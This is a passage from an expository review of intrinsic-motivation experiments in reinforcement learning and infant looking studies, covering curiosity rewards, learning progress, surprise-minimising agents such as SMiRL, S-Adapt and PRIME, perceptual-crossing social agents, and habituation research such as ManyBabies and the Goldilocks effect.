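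Mavor-Parker and colleagues propose an experiment of this kind for mice in a virtual corridor. In one part, a response sends the mouse to a fixed place, and in another, to a random place. The experiment would test what acetylcholine, a chemical messenger in the brain, signals about uncertainty. If it tracks what the mouse has yet to learn, acetylcholine levels should fall in both parts as the mouse gains experience. If it tracks irreducible noise, levels should fall where the destination is fixed and stay high where it is random.

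## Experiments in which the stimulus is another agent

A lamp, a repeating pattern and a coin stay the same however long an agent watches them, but another agent may react to being watched. If the other agent learns, its behaviour also changes while the first agent is still learning to predict it. Its behaviour is rarely random, because it has habits and aims. The first agent may therefore never run out of prediction error that it can reduce by learning.

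Suppose the room with three stimuli also contains a partner, D. Each visit reduces the error on D by a tenth, as at B, but after every ten visits D changes its habits and the error returns to 1. The error at the start of a visit is never below 0.39, so an error-seeker prefers D to the coin at C, where the error is 0.25. An agent rewarded for each fall in error receives a reward of at least 0.039 per visit, which is more than the staying cost of 0.02, so it has no reason to leave D either.

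Whether the agent stays with D depends on how it measures progress. If it compares the mean of its last ten errors with the mean of the ten before, each mean covers one full cycle of D's habits, so the two are always equal. The agent then measures no progress and leaves. Leaving is reasonable, because the agent predicts D no better after a hundred visits than after ten. Its predictions could improve only if D's changes followed a rule it could discover, such as D responding to what the agent does.

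### Choosing among moving displays

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, simulated a robot that stood in the middle of a room and could only turn to look around. Each quarter of the room held one display made of plain spheres, and the robot could see only one display at a time. In the static display the sphere stayed still, in the periodic display it went back and forth between two points, and in the noise display it kept moving in random directions. The fourth display was "animate", and its behaviour varied between experiments:

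- In *reaching*, a sphere visited several objects in turn.
- In *chasing*, one sphere fled from another.
- In *mimicry*, one sphere copied the path of a randomly moving sphere after a delay.
- In *peekaboo*, a sphere hid when the robot looked at it, peeped out if the robot kept looking, and came back when the robot looked away.

Each behaviour had a strict version and a partly random one, for eight versions in all. Only the peekaboo sphere reacted to the robot. The spheres had no faces, so the robot could tell the displays apart only by how the spheres moved.

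The robot's reward compared two copies of its world model. The new copy learned from each batch of observations, while the old copy followed slowly:

old ← 0.9995 × old + 0.0005 × new.

The reward was the old copy's error minus the new copy's error on the same observations. As with other progress rewards, the robot therefore gets little reward from the noise and static displays. It gets reward from a chase while the new copy predicts the chase better than the old copy does. Once the new copy stops improving, the old copy comes to predict as well as the new one over some thousands of updates, and the reward fades. Because both copies predict the same observations, the robot can't get reward just by turning from a hard display to an easy one.

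Kim and colleagues measured attention by dividing the number of time steps with the animate display in view by the number with a noise display in view. The first column of figures below comes from their regression over 371 runs and applies to the strict reaching display with a single world model for the whole room. The second column counts the animate behaviours, out of eight, for which the robot fixated on noise, and the third counts those for which it divided its attention much as a randomly turning robot would. The last column gives final performance, the inverse of prediction error, in a room with three noise displays and one animate display.

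| Reward | Animate steps per noise step | Fixated on noise | Indifferent | Performance relative to random turning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress, slowly updated old model | 3.04 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 13.79 |
| Progress, old model one update behind | 0.88 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 2.46 |
| Random network distillation | 0.27 | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 0.85 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.10 | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.76 |
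| Error-seeking | 0.01 | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0.59 |
| None (random turning) | 0.80 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 |

The animate display got about three quarters of the robot's time on these two kinds of display with the slowly updated old model, a little under half with random turning, and almost none with the error-seeking reward. These averages are over runs that varied a great deal, and the regression accounts for less than half of the variation. The performance comparison also uses only the best five of ten runs for each method.

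The second row shows that the results depend heavily on how progress is measured. When the old model was only one update behind, the two copies were usually too similar for their difference to guide the robot. Disagreement did much worse than it had in Mountain Car, where the television had little effect on it. Kim and colleagues found that the three models never converged on a common prediction for the random sphere, so their disagreement about it persisted.

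The progress-driven robot typically turned to the animate display early, watched it closely for a while, and lost interest once the display became predictable. The robot treated the display as a harder pattern, which was accurate because every sphere followed a fixed program. The experiment shows that learning progress can lead an agent to attend to others without any built-in interest in them. It can't show whether an agent would stay with a partner that keeps changing, and Kim and colleagues name rooms full of curious agents as a next step.

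The robot also had considerable help, since it received the exact positions of the spheres in view instead of pictures, and its designers told it which spheres belonged together. In *Deep Curiosity Loops in Social Environments* (2018), a curiosity-driven learner given videos of social scenes came to assign high value to faces and hands. Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which they showed moving spherical robots to twelve adults, who looked mostly at the animate ones. The researchers consider the pilot too small to decide which reward describes people best.

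### A partner that answers

The robot in Kim's room could only look, whereas the young AIBO robot in *Discovering communication* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2006) could also make sounds of varying pitch and length. The paper extended the playmat experiment by adding these sounds and a second, "adult" robot. The adult imitated each sound in a lower voice, but only if the young robot was looking towards it while making the sound. The young robot was still rewarded for learning progress, and it had no information that the adult was different from the toys.

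As before, the robot first aimed its actions at the wrong targets, for instance trying to bite the adult, and then learned which toy to bite and which to bash. Finally, it concentrated on making sounds towards the adult and listening to the replies. Most runs, each lasting about half a day, went through these stages in this order.

Oudeyer and Kaplan explain that vocal exchange came last because it was harder to learn. Biting and bashing changed sensors that were either on or off, whereas the adult's replies varied continuously in pitch and length. If so, the adult did not have to be social to attract the robot, and a wall that echoed only when the robot faced it should have attracted it at the same stage.

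The adult robot's replies followed a simple rule, so this source of progress should also have run out. But the published run ends while the learning robot is still talking, so it doesn't show the robot leaving. Oudeyer and Kaplan suggest that children stay interested in communication because parents adjust to what the child can do and new challenges keep appearing, from imitating sounds to working out what words mean. Their adult robot did not adjust to the learner.

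### Perceptual crossing

In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) of Google DeepMind reached the opposite conclusion about curiosity. Their experiment tested whether a drive to understand is enough to make agents seek each other's company, or whether they also need a drive to *be* understood.

They used the perceptual-crossing task, which psychologists had designed for people. Two participants each move a point around a circle that they cannot see, and feel a buzz whenever their point meets something. It may be one of three things:

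- the other participant, in which case both feel the buzz;
- the other's "shadow", which stays a fixed distance from the other participant and copies every movement, but whose owner feels nothing when someone touches it;
- a fixed object.

A participant feels the same buzz on touching the other person or that person's shadow. The shadow copies the person's movements exactly, so only responses to contact distinguish the two. Human pairs nevertheless spend most of their time with each other, often taking turns to move and wait.

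In the simulation, the circle had a circumference of 1, the shadow was 0.2 away from its owner, and an agent could move 0.05 to the left or right or stay still. Each episode lasted 100 steps. The agent observed its own position, its last action, its last reward, and whether it had just felt a buzz. A separate network predicted whether the next step would bring a buzz and gave a confidence p in that prediction. The curiosity reward was

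r = 1 − p if the prediction was right,

r = pⁿ if it was wrong,

where n is a fixed exponent. The agent therefore earns most when it is right despite being unsure, or wrong despite being sure. Fernando and colleagues compare this to a scientist who sets up a situation with a confident prediction and tries to contradict it.

The formula rewards an agent for finding places where its predictor is overconfident, which is quite different from rewarding learning progress. With n = 4 and a buzz that comes at random half the time, an agent that knows the odds has a confidence of 0.5. It receives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.06, or about 0.28, per step for as long as it stays, so the reward does not fade on noise. An agent that is wrongly 90 percent confident receives more, about 0.38. Fernando and colleagues call this an "active inference type" of curiosity, but the formula contains neither of the information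 terms in expected free energy.

With this reward alone, the agents showed no overall preference for each other. They strongly preferred each other for a short period early in training, while the reward still came mostly from correct predictions. The preference disappeared later, when the reward came mostly from confident mistakes. The agents then typically made a predictable crossing with some object, moved away, and repeatedly came back to it.

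### Rewards that need a partner

Fernando and colleagues then replaced curiosity with rewards for being understood. For their imitation reward, they split the agent's last ten steps into two halves and compared when the buzz started or stopped in each. The agent earned a reward if it produced a pattern by moving and then felt the same pattern while standing still, as if the other agent had copied it. It also earned a reward for the reverse, when it felt a pattern while standing still and then reproduced it by moving. A reward just for behaving alike would fail, because two agents could earn it by both standing still.

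The second reward, which was more general, used *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If an agent's movements form one of two equally likely patterns, and each is always followed by a different pattern, the movements and what follows share one bit. The agent earned a reward when its actions became more informative about what it felt next ("influence"), and when what it felt became more informative about its next actions ("impressionability"). It computed each part as the mutual information over its last 20 short stretches of experience minus that over the oldest 15 of them. Like learning progress, this reward depends on change, so a relationship that has settled completely should earn little.

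In a third version, both agents could react only after a two-step delay, so each had to anticipate the other to earn the same reward.

All three versions made the agents prefer each other. In the imitation and mutual-influence runs, crossings with the other agent far outnumbered those with the shadow or the fixed object. The agents fell into stereotyped routines under the imitation reward, while their exchanges were more varied under mutual influence. The delayed agents learned to travel round the circle together, though one occasionally stopped and then caught up. By about 1,500 rounds of training under mutual influence, crossings with the other agent had declined although rewards were still rising, because the agents were making better use of each meeting.

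Removing the reward for impressionability did not reduce contact, since an agent rewarded for influencing another has to stay close to it and so can be influenced in turn. But that reward mattered in a further task, where one agent saw a signal and earned points whenever the *other*, which earned none, was in the correct half of the circle. With both parts of the mutual-information reward, the first agent learned to guide the second, in effect rewarding it with interaction. Without any mutual-information reward, the second agent did not cooperate, and when both agents were rewarded only for influence, guiding became harder.

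These results show that the reciprocal rewards are sufficient to keep two agents together, but the rewards largely specify that outcome. An agent that stands still beside a fixed object never feels the buzz start or stop, so it receives no imitation reward. Fernando and colleagues criticise earlier simulations for rewarding agents directly for being near each other. Their own rewards avoid this because an agent computes them from its own actions and sensations, but these rewards still require something that moves while the agent waits. Each pair also trained together, so an agent may have learned to deal only with its own partner.

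### Whether curiosity could have been enough

Fernando and colleagues attribute the failure of curiosity to the fact that every predictor has limits, and an agent can always find surprises at those limits without a partner. This explains well why their reward failed, but it does not apply to learning progress or to information gain about how the world works. The experiment tested one formula in five runs, in a one-dimensional world with one kind of sensation. It therefore shows that not every curiosity reward produces a preference for others, but some still might.

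Kim's results are compatible with this. Kim's error-seeking robot also failed to prefer the animate display, and only a progress reward produced a strong preference. The tasks differ in other ways too. Kim's robot saw exact positions and chose between displays designed to be easy, learnable or random. Fernando's agents had to infer everything from a buzz, and neither the fixed object nor the shadow was a source of pure noise. Kim's animate spheres had patterns worth learning from the start, whereas each of Fernando's curious agents faced a partner that was also only looking for surprises and may have offered little to learn.

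So neither study tests the most informative case, a progress reward in the perceptual-crossing task. The agents would probably seek each other out while both were learning. If they then settled into a routine, the reward would fade and they should drift apart, but they might stay together if they kept inventing new routines.

Other curiosity rewards have produced social behaviour without a social reward. In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents* (2023), a simulated infant shared a room with a ball and a caregiver that responded to what the infant did. Rewards for novelty and for disagreement among models both led the infant to interact with the caregiver. An infant rewarded for prediction error instead kept hitting the ball when the caregiver rolled it, because its error there stayed high. The caregiver attracted curious infants because it made things happen in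 a room where little else did, which suggests that a machine that reliably set the ball rolling might have done as well.

Attachment to a familiar companion is harder to explain by curiosity. *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021) raised artificial agents with a single object, as in experiments on imprinting in newborn animals, and later let them choose between that object and new ones. The agents spent more time with the familiar object, but only if learning stopped after the early period. If learning continued, they kept seeking unpredictable experiences.

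In a second paper, *Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025), Fernando, Banarse and Osindero make a narrower claim about communication. They argue that a drive to understand might explain private insight, but that it is less clear that it explains why people try to put their insights into words, gestures or art. They point out that apes can notice their own uncertainty and look for more information, yet do not invent signs to tell others how it feels. Their claim could be true even if curiosity alone were enough to keep two agents together.

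## Experiments with agents that minimise surprise or combine both drives

Most of the agents in the experiments so far were driven by curiosity, but engineers have also built agents that avoid surprise. In theory, such an agent settles beside the most predictable thing it can find, yet some of them learned to do difficult things. Other engineers have tried to combine the two drives in one agent, so that it explores while there is something to learn and settles down afterwards.

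### Rewarding the familiar

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, rewarded simulated agents for being in situations like those they had already been in. Researchers now use the method mainly as a baseline for newer ones, but it is still the simplest working version of the drive. At each step of an episode (one run from a starting position to a reset), the agent does the following:

1. It chooses an action and observes the new state s.
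2. It receives the reward r = log p(s), where p is a probability distribution that summarises the states it has met so far in the episode.
3. It adds s to its record and updates p.

The agent's reward is the negative of its surprise. At the reset, the agent discards its record but keeps what it has learned about how to act.

The distribution can be very simple. In Tetris, it consists of one number for each cell of the board, the share of the time that a block has occupied that cell. If the share is 0.1, finding the cell full adds log 0.1 = −2.3 to the reward, and finding it empty adds log 0.9 = −0.1.

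The same state can therefore bring a different reward later in the episode. To make the reward predictable, Berseth and colleagues add the parameters of p and the number of steps so far to the agent's observations. The agent can then learn that an unfamiliar place becomes familiar if it stays there.

Suppose the agent is outdoors, where four kinds of weather are equally common, and can enter a shelter that always looks the same. It starts by counting each of the five views once, so that none has a probability of zero. After 20 steps outdoors, another step there carries about 2.1 bits of surprise and the first step into the shelter carries 4.6, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would never go in. The shelter becomes less surprising than the outdoors at the eighth step inside, and going in lowers total surprise if the agent stays for about 20 steps.

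This kind of surprise differs from the prediction errors in the three-stimulus room because p does not depend on the order of states. Suppose the patterned display B alternates between red and blue. A world model soon learns to predict every flash, but p still gives each colour a probability of one half, so each observation has one bit of surprise, as at the coin display C. A SMiRL agent would stay with the steady lamp A. Without the lamp, it would have no reason to prefer the pattern to the coin.

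### Skill in unstable worlds, inactivity in stable ones

Berseth and colleagues chose worlds in which surprising things happen whatever the agent does. In Tetris, pieces keep falling, and a row disappears only when the player fills it. Untidy boards differ from one another much more than nearly empty ones do, so a surprise minimiser has a reason to clear rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, the agent played almost perfectly and no longer lost, matching an agent trained directly to avoid losing. Agents rewarded for errors on a learned summary, or by random network distillation, stacked the blocks in increasingly varied patterns and played worse as training went on.

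In two scenarios from the game Doom, the SMiRL agent learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself against the ground, and on a narrow pedestal it kept its balance while boxes flew at it. The curious agents jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal because they could fall in many different ways.

Another test, in a haunted house, required the agent to accept surprise now for less surprise later. Enemies pursued the agent, and it could escape to a safe room through doors whose positions changed in every episode. The best policy was to search for the doors, although searching was surprising, and then stay in the safe room. An agent trained only to minimise surprise did not explore enough to learn this policy. It succeeded when the experimenters added a reward for visiting rarely seen places. So an agent may need another drive to explore enough,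 even when exploring would reduce its surprise in the long run.

Berseth and colleagues measured how unstable a world is by comparing the entropy, or average surprise, of the states that different agents visit. The table shows how much a novelty-seeker (random network distillation) and a surprise minimiser each changed this entropy relative to an agent that acts at random. A negative sum of the two changes indicates an unstable world.

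| Game | Novelty-seeker | Surprise minimiser | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, Defend the Line | −0.3 | −43.1 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | 1.5 | −11.9 | −10.4 |
| Doom, Take Cover | −1.2 | −7.3 | −8.5 |
| Carnival (Atari) | 20.4 | −23.1 | −2.7 |
| Gravitar (Atari) | 30.8 | −26.5 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk (Atari) | 17.2 | −2.9 | 14.3 |

In the two Doom scenarios, the enemies already create so much variety that seeking novelty adds none, and an agent has to act skilfully to reduce that variety. In Berzerk, by contrast, little happens unless the agent makes it happen, so a surprise minimiser can get close to the lowest available entropy by doing almost nothing. Berseth and colleagues expected their method to do badly in most Atari games for this reason.

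Even in the unstable worlds, the agent learned to reduce surprise by ending episodes early, and its designers had to prevent this. In Doom, it learned to die as soon as possible, because every new episode began in much the same state. Berseth and colleagues made it invulnerable during training. In Tetris, it quickly stacked all the pieces in one tower, which also ended the game early and with little variety, so they let the episode, and the agent's record of it, continue after each lost game. The agent therefore learned to stay alive partly because dying no longer reduced surprise. An animal dies only once and so doesn't need such a rule, but the example shows that low surprise and survival are different goals, and that an agent can pursue the first at the expense of the second.

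The designers can also put states into the agent's record before the episode starts. With a chequerboard pattern in the record, the agent tried to build one in Tetris, and with examples of walking, the humanoid learned to walk faster and fell less. These entries play the same role as the built-in expectations in Friston's reply to the dark-room problem, and they determine whether the same drive produces an empty board or a chequerboard.

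### Choosing the drive by trial

If seeking surprise works in some worlds and avoiding it works in others, an agent could try both and keep the better one. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, built such an agent, S-Adapt. It treats the choice as a *bandit problem*, like that of a gambler finding out which of several slot machines pays best. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one of the two drives. It favours the one with better results so far, but adds a bonus for a drive it has rarely tried.

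The agent has no outside task, so it needs some other way to judge the results. Hugessen and colleagues use

f = |(H − H_random) / H_random|,

where H is the entropy of the states in the episode and H_random is the entropy that an agent reaches by acting at random. If H_random is 10, and the agent reaches 14 by seeking surprise and 9 by avoiding it, the two drives score 0.4 and 0.1, and the agent learns to seek surprise. The idea is that an agent which moves entropy a long way in either direction must have some control over its world.

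Hugessen and colleagues tested agents that avoid surprise and agents that seek it in two kinds of grid. In Maze, the agent has one goal to find, and nothing else moves. In Butterflies, the agent can catch butterflies that fly at random. An agent that only avoided surprise stood still in the maze, but it caught butterflies, because each catch left one fewer thing moving. An agent that only sought surprise found the goal of the maze, but it avoided the butterflies, so they kept moving.

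S-Adapt learned to seek surprise in the maze and to avoid it in Tetris. In a 32-by-32 Butterflies grid, it also learned to avoid surprise and caught more than half of the butterflies. In the 10-by-10 grid, however, it settled on seeking surprise and stayed away from the butterflies. Even an agent that moves at random catches most of them in this small grid, so catching them all changes the entropy no more than dodging them does. The paper's claim that S-Adapt earned high task rewards in all of these simple worlds is therefore overstated.

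Further tests varied the number of butterflies in the large grid. S-Adapt avoided them when there were many, caught nearly all of them when there were very few, and kept switching at densities in between. Whether it approached or avoided butterflies therefore depended on how often a random agent would have bumped into them. The feedback measures how much the agent changes its world, whether or not the change is useful.

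S-Adapt had mixed results in games that the researchers had not designed for the purpose. In simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout, it scored about as well as an agent trained on the score. In Space Invaders and Seaquest, good players and random ones produced similar entropy, so controlling entropy gave the agent little guidance. S-Adapt also switches drives only between episodes, so it cannot explore a room and then settle down in it within an episode, which is what combining the drives was supposed to achieve.

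In *A Mixture of Surprises for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2022) used a simpler method that switches drives at a fixed time within each episode. They trained one agent with two separate sets of skills. It practises the surprise-seeking set in the first half of every episode and the surprise-avoiding set in the second. They kept the sets apart because adding the two rewards would not combine the drives. A reward of *a* times surprise minus *b* times surprise equals (*a* − *b*) times surprise, which is just one of the two drives at a different strength.

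The agent can later use skills from either set to learn a task, and on a standard benchmark it did better than agents that had only sought surprise. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a household robot that mostly does routine chores but may have to put out a fire. Training on their schedule prepares a robot for both, but doesn't teach it to recognise when a fire has started. The agent switches drives at the halfway point, regardless of how much it has learned about the room.

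### One reward for exploring and for settling down

In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) object to switching because it keeps changing what the agent is learning to maximise. Their method, PRIME, is meant to produce both kinds of behaviour from a single reward.

They start from expected free energy and remove the agent's preferences. They also drop the information about the current state, which the agent can see in full. The information about how the world works remains, and they add a penalty for randomness in what happens next:

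U = information gain − λR.

R is the surprise that the next state would carry on average even if the agent knew exactly how the world works, and λ is a weight that the designer chooses. Let T be the surprise that the agent expects with its present knowledge. The information gain is the part of T that learning can remove, or T − R. Therefore

U = (T − R) − λR = T − (1 + λ)R.

An agent that seeks prediction error maximises the total error T, while one that seeks information maximises T − R, where R is the error due to noise. PRIME gives R a weight greater than 1, as Mavor-Parker and colleagues' agent did when its weight η was set to 2.

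Suppose a display has two lights. The first follows one of 16 equally likely patterns, and each look rules out half of those that are left. The second goes on or off at random. During the first four looks, T is 2 bits and R is 1 bit. With λ at 0.5, the value Furutanpey and Dustdar used, U is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The steady lamp scores 0, so the agent studies the display. By the fifth look it knows the pattern, T has fallen to 1 bit, and U is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. The agent then leaves for the lamp. The reward function hasn't changed, but the agent has nothing left to learn from the display, so only the penalty remains.

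The weight λ has to suit the environment. With λ above 1, the display would score below 0 from the start and the agent would never learn the pattern. Even with λ at 0.5, the agent has no reason to watch a coin of unknown bias, because the first flip provides 0.28 bits of information but incurs a penalty of 0.36.

Furutanpey and Dustdar reduce the noise penalty when the next four steps lead to places the agent knows little about, so that it can cross a noisy area to reach something learnable. They also hold the reward fixed for 1,000 steps at a time, so that it doesn't keep changing while the agent learns. The reward can still change when each period ends, so PRIME reduces the problem with switching but doesn't remove it. Their proof that only the noise penalty remains once the agent has learned a region assumes that the learning converges, which they do not establish.

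### How PRIME performed

PRIME does not learn to predict the next state. Furutanpey and Dustdar planned to estimate information gain from the disagreement among five networks that predict the agent's rewards. But the networks learned from the same targets, and their predictions soon converged. The disagreement fell to about 10⁻⁷ in Butterflies and even lower in Maze, far too small to guide the agent.

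The program therefore relied on counting visits. The value of an action that the agent has tried N times in a given situation is

0.405 × tanh²(1/√(N + 1)),

which is 0.23 on the first try and 0.004 on the hundredth. (The function tanh is nearly equal to its input when the input is small, so the value eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/N.)

Furutanpey and Dustdar tested PRIME in two 10-by-10 grids modelled on those of Hugessen and colleagues. One has six butterflies and the other has a goal to reach. They ran each method 15 times. In the table, "best" means the highest average over 20 consecutive episodes.

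| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best, butterflies | Best, share of episodes reaching the goal in Maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 2.29 | not given | 0.00 |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 3.94 | 0.01 |
| Disagreement among models | 1.72 | 2.99 | 1.00 |
| Random network distillation | 3.26 | 4.32 | 1.00 |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 5.01 | 0.79 |
| Trained on the task | 4.11 | 5.66 | 0.93 |

PRIME did reasonably well in both grids with the same settings. SMiRL failed completely in the maze, and in the other grid it caught few more butterflies than the 2.45 caught by an agent that walked to the centre and waited. But random network distillation, a much simpler and older method, also worked in both grids and did better than PRIME in the maze. Furutanpey and Dustdar also chose PRIME's settings with these two grids in mind but left the other methods at their published defaults.

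A preference for calm probably doesn't explain why PRIME caught butterflies either. PRIME counts visits separately for each combination of the agent's position, its action and the number of butterflies left, so each catch makes every cell in the grid new again. Furutanpey and Dustdar themselves describe the agent in this grid as a novelty-seeker. The noise penalty contributed little to the catching, because the agent's prospects of learning cancelled the penalty in about 70 percent of the batches of experience late in training, and in 94 percent in the maze.

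The count leaves out the butterflies' positions, so the designers had decided in advance which part of the world the agent would ignore as noise. The noise also did not last, because caught butterflies did not come back. Neither grid contained anything like a noisy television, and Furutanpey and Dustdar leave that test and a comparison with S-Adapt and the mixture of surprises to later work. The evidence for PRIME so far is two small demonstrations, which support the claim that it explores but hardly test the claim that it then seeks out calm.

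In the maze, PRIME reached the goal in only 4 percent of episodes by the end of training, and the other agents without a task reward also stopped going there. The agent trained on the task kept reaching the goal in 14 of its 15 runs. The theory predicts this pattern. Furutanpey and Dustdar suggest saving the agent at its best and then training it on a task, to make use of its exploration before it loses interest.

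### A robot that learns commands

An agent can also seek information gain while learning a task. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), Tinker, Doya and Tani simulated a robot with two wheels and an arm that learned to follow commands such as "push red cube". They combined six verbs, six colours and five objects into 180 commands, trained the robot on 60 of them and tested it on the rest. Whenever the robot achieved any possible goal, a tutor's voice named what it had done, even if it had been given a different command.

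The robot's world model and the part that chooses its actions pull in opposite directions. Both use the divergence between what the robot believes about its situation before and after an observation. The world model learns to make this divergence small, as in ordinary free energy. The robot's actions earn a reward for making it large:

reward = information gain + task reward + randomness of movement,

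with a weight on the first and last terms. The robot therefore looks for experiences that change its beliefs, and the world model learns from them until they no longer do. The robot doesn't calculate the expected free energy of each plan. It learns from experience which actions have tended to bring these rewards.

After 60,000 episodes, robots with curiosity about all their senses, including the tutor's voice, carried out 85.1 percent of the untrained commands correctly. Robots without curiosity managed 41 percent, but reached 80.8 percent after twice as much training, so curiosity sped up learning but wasn't essential to it. With a smaller vocabulary that allowed only 48 commands, the curious robots' success on untrained commands fell to 29 percent, presumably because they had too few examples to separate the meaning of a verb from that of a colour or an object.

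Halfway through training, the robots often played with the objects without following commands, but by the end they followed commands quickly. That fits a curiosity reward that fades, leaving the task reward to guide their behaviour. But each episode ended as soon as the robot succeeded, so the experiment can't show whether it would have stayed with the object. Tinker and colleagues also reward information about the current state rather than about how the world works. Mantiuk and colleagues' Dreamer agent had a similar reward and fixated on randomly moving walls. The robot's arena had no comparable source of noise, so this study doesn't show whether the robot would have fixated on one.

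### After the stimulus is learned

The designs differ most clearly once the agent has learned all it can about a stimulus. The table shows how an agent with each reward is predicted to behave towards a quiet stimulus, like the steady lamp, and one that stays random, like the coin.

| Agent | Quiet stimulus | Random stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| SMiRL | Stays | Makes it quieter if it can, otherwise leaves for somewhere quieter |
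| S-Adapt | Stays if it has chosen to avoid surprise, otherwise moves on | Quietens or leaves it if avoiding surprise, otherwise keeps coming back |
| Mixture of surprises | Moves on in the first half of the episode, stays in the second | Keeps coming back in the first half, leaves in the second |
| PRIME | Stays only if there is nothing left to learn elsewhere | Leaves |
| Tinker's robot | Stays only if the task rewards it | Depends on whether its description of the world includes the noise |

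SMiRL and PRIME both end up somewhere quiet, so an observer who saw only their final behaviour could easily confuse them. They would behave differently when given a choice between the alternating display and the lamp. Once PRIME had learned that red follows blue, the display would have no irreducible noise and would score 0, the same as the lamp, so PRIME would have no reason to prefer either. SMiRL would still get one bit of surprise from every flash, so it would go to the lamp. No one has run this comparison, and none of these experiments directly measured how long an agent stayed with a stimulus after it had finished learning about it.

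## Infant studies: when looking stops

Infants cannot follow instructions or say what interests them, so developmental psychologists record where they look and for how long. In a typical experiment, a baby sits on a parent's lap in front of a screen, and the trial begins only once the baby is looking at it. The experimenter then times how long the baby keeps looking, which directly measures engagement after the baby has reached the stimulus.

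Researchers use three main designs:

- In a *habituation* experiment, the infant sees the same picture repeatedly and looks at it less each time. The experimenter then shows a new picture. If looking recovers (*dishabituation*), the infant can tell the two apart.
- In a *paired-preference* experiment, the infant first sees one picture for a while, then sees it side by side with a new one. The measure is the share of looking that goes to the new picture.
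- In a *look-away* experiment, a sequence of events runs until the infant looks away for a second or two, and the experimenter records the event at which this happens.

The table shows what each drive predicts if the infant can learn the picture completely and the rest of the room is dull.

| Drive | Repeated picture | Familiar or new picture | Random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-seeking | Looks less and less | New | Keeps looking |
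| Learning progress or information gain | Looks less and less | New, or familiar if learning starts slowly | Looks away |
| Novelty | Looks less and less | New | Looks away once every event is familiar |
| Low error | Keeps looking | Familiar | Looks away to something more predictable |

Infants habituate, which counts against a simple preference for low error, because a picture the infant has learned is the most predictable stimulus available. Distinguishing between the other drives requires a finer measurement.

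### From the familiar to the new

Hunter and Ames (1988) proposed a model of when infants prefer a familiar picture to a new one. In *ManyBabies 5*, Kosie, Zettersten and colleagues (2023) call it the most influential account of infants' looking preferences. In this model, an infant starts with no preference between two pictures. After a short exposure to one of them, the infant prefers that picture because it has not finished encoding it. Once it has finished, it prefers the new one. Older infants switch sooner, and complex pictures delay the switch.

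A progress-seeker behaves like this only if learning starts slowly. Suppose that the error on a picture starts at 1 and that successive looks reduce it by 0.05, 0.15, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.03. After one to four looks, another look at the same picture brings more progress than a first look at a new picture of the same kind. After five looks it brings less, and the infant switches. In the three-stimulus room, the first visit to the lamp or the patterned display brings the most progress, so an agent choosing between a familiar lamp and an identical new one would always choose the new one.

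Researchers cannot see how much of a picture an infant has encoded. In *A stimulus-computable rational model of visual habituation in infants and adults*, Cao, Raz, Frank and colleagues object that researchers can therefore use the model to explain almost any result afterwards, by placing the infants at whichever point on the curve fits.

In a study designed by ManyBabies, an international network of infant laboratories, Kosie and colleagues plan to test at least 1,280 infants aged 3 to 15 months at about 40 laboratories. Each infant sees a figure until they have looked at it for a total of 5, 10 or 15 seconds. The figure then appears next to a new one in two five-second tests, with their sides swapped between tests. The figures are computer-generated creatures with one or four appendages, and fractals with three or six repetitions of a shape. A sample of this size has a better than 95 percent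 chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations.

*ManyBabies 5* has a public plan but no published results. An earlier draft of the plan set June 2024 as the end of data collection, but *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) still described the project as under way in June 2026. Lancaster University's project page gives August 2026 as the end date for the university's part.

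Even a clear result might be only weak evidence about drives. The plan's main predictions are that the preference for the new figure grows with exposure and age, and is stronger for simple figures. But an infant who never prefers the familiar figure, and just gets steadily more bored with it, would also show a preference for the new one that grows with exposure. Hunter and Ames add a stage at which infants look more at the familiar figure, so the trials with only five seconds of exposure matter most.

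Marcus and colleagues (1999) played 7-month-olds syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ti". Fifteen of the 16 infants then listened longer to new syllables that broke the pattern, by 40 percent on average. When Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in 30 laboratories, in *ManyBabies 3*, the 650 infants in the main analysis showed no difference in listening time between the patterns. They may not have learned the rule, or they may have learned it and found both patterns equally interesting. Either way, a striking result from a few dozen infants calls for some caution, and most of the results below come from samples that are not much larger.

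### Too predictable or too surprising

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, asked at which event in a sequence infants stop looking. They showed 42 infants aged 7 and 8 months a series of displays in which a patterned box kept opening. The first time it opened, the box always contained an object, such as a toy fire truck. After that, the object was there with a fixed probability, which varied between displays from 0 to 1. Each display ran for at most a minute and ended sooner if the infant looked away for a second.

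To measure surprise, Kidd and colleagues used an ideal learner, a program that counts what has happened so far. It starts as if it had already seen each of the two outcomes once, so

p = (times this outcome has occurred + 1) / (openings so far + 2).

After the truck has appeared ten times in a row, the program gives it a probability of 11/12, and seeing it again carries 0.13 bits of surprise. An empty box would carry 3.6 bits. If the truck has appeared five times and been missing five times, either outcome carries one bit.

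The infants were most likely to look away when an event was either very unsurprising or very surprising. They were least likely to look away at about 1.25 bits of surprise, a probability of 0.42. A second experiment with 30 infants used three boxes, each containing a different object, and produced the same U-shaped curve.

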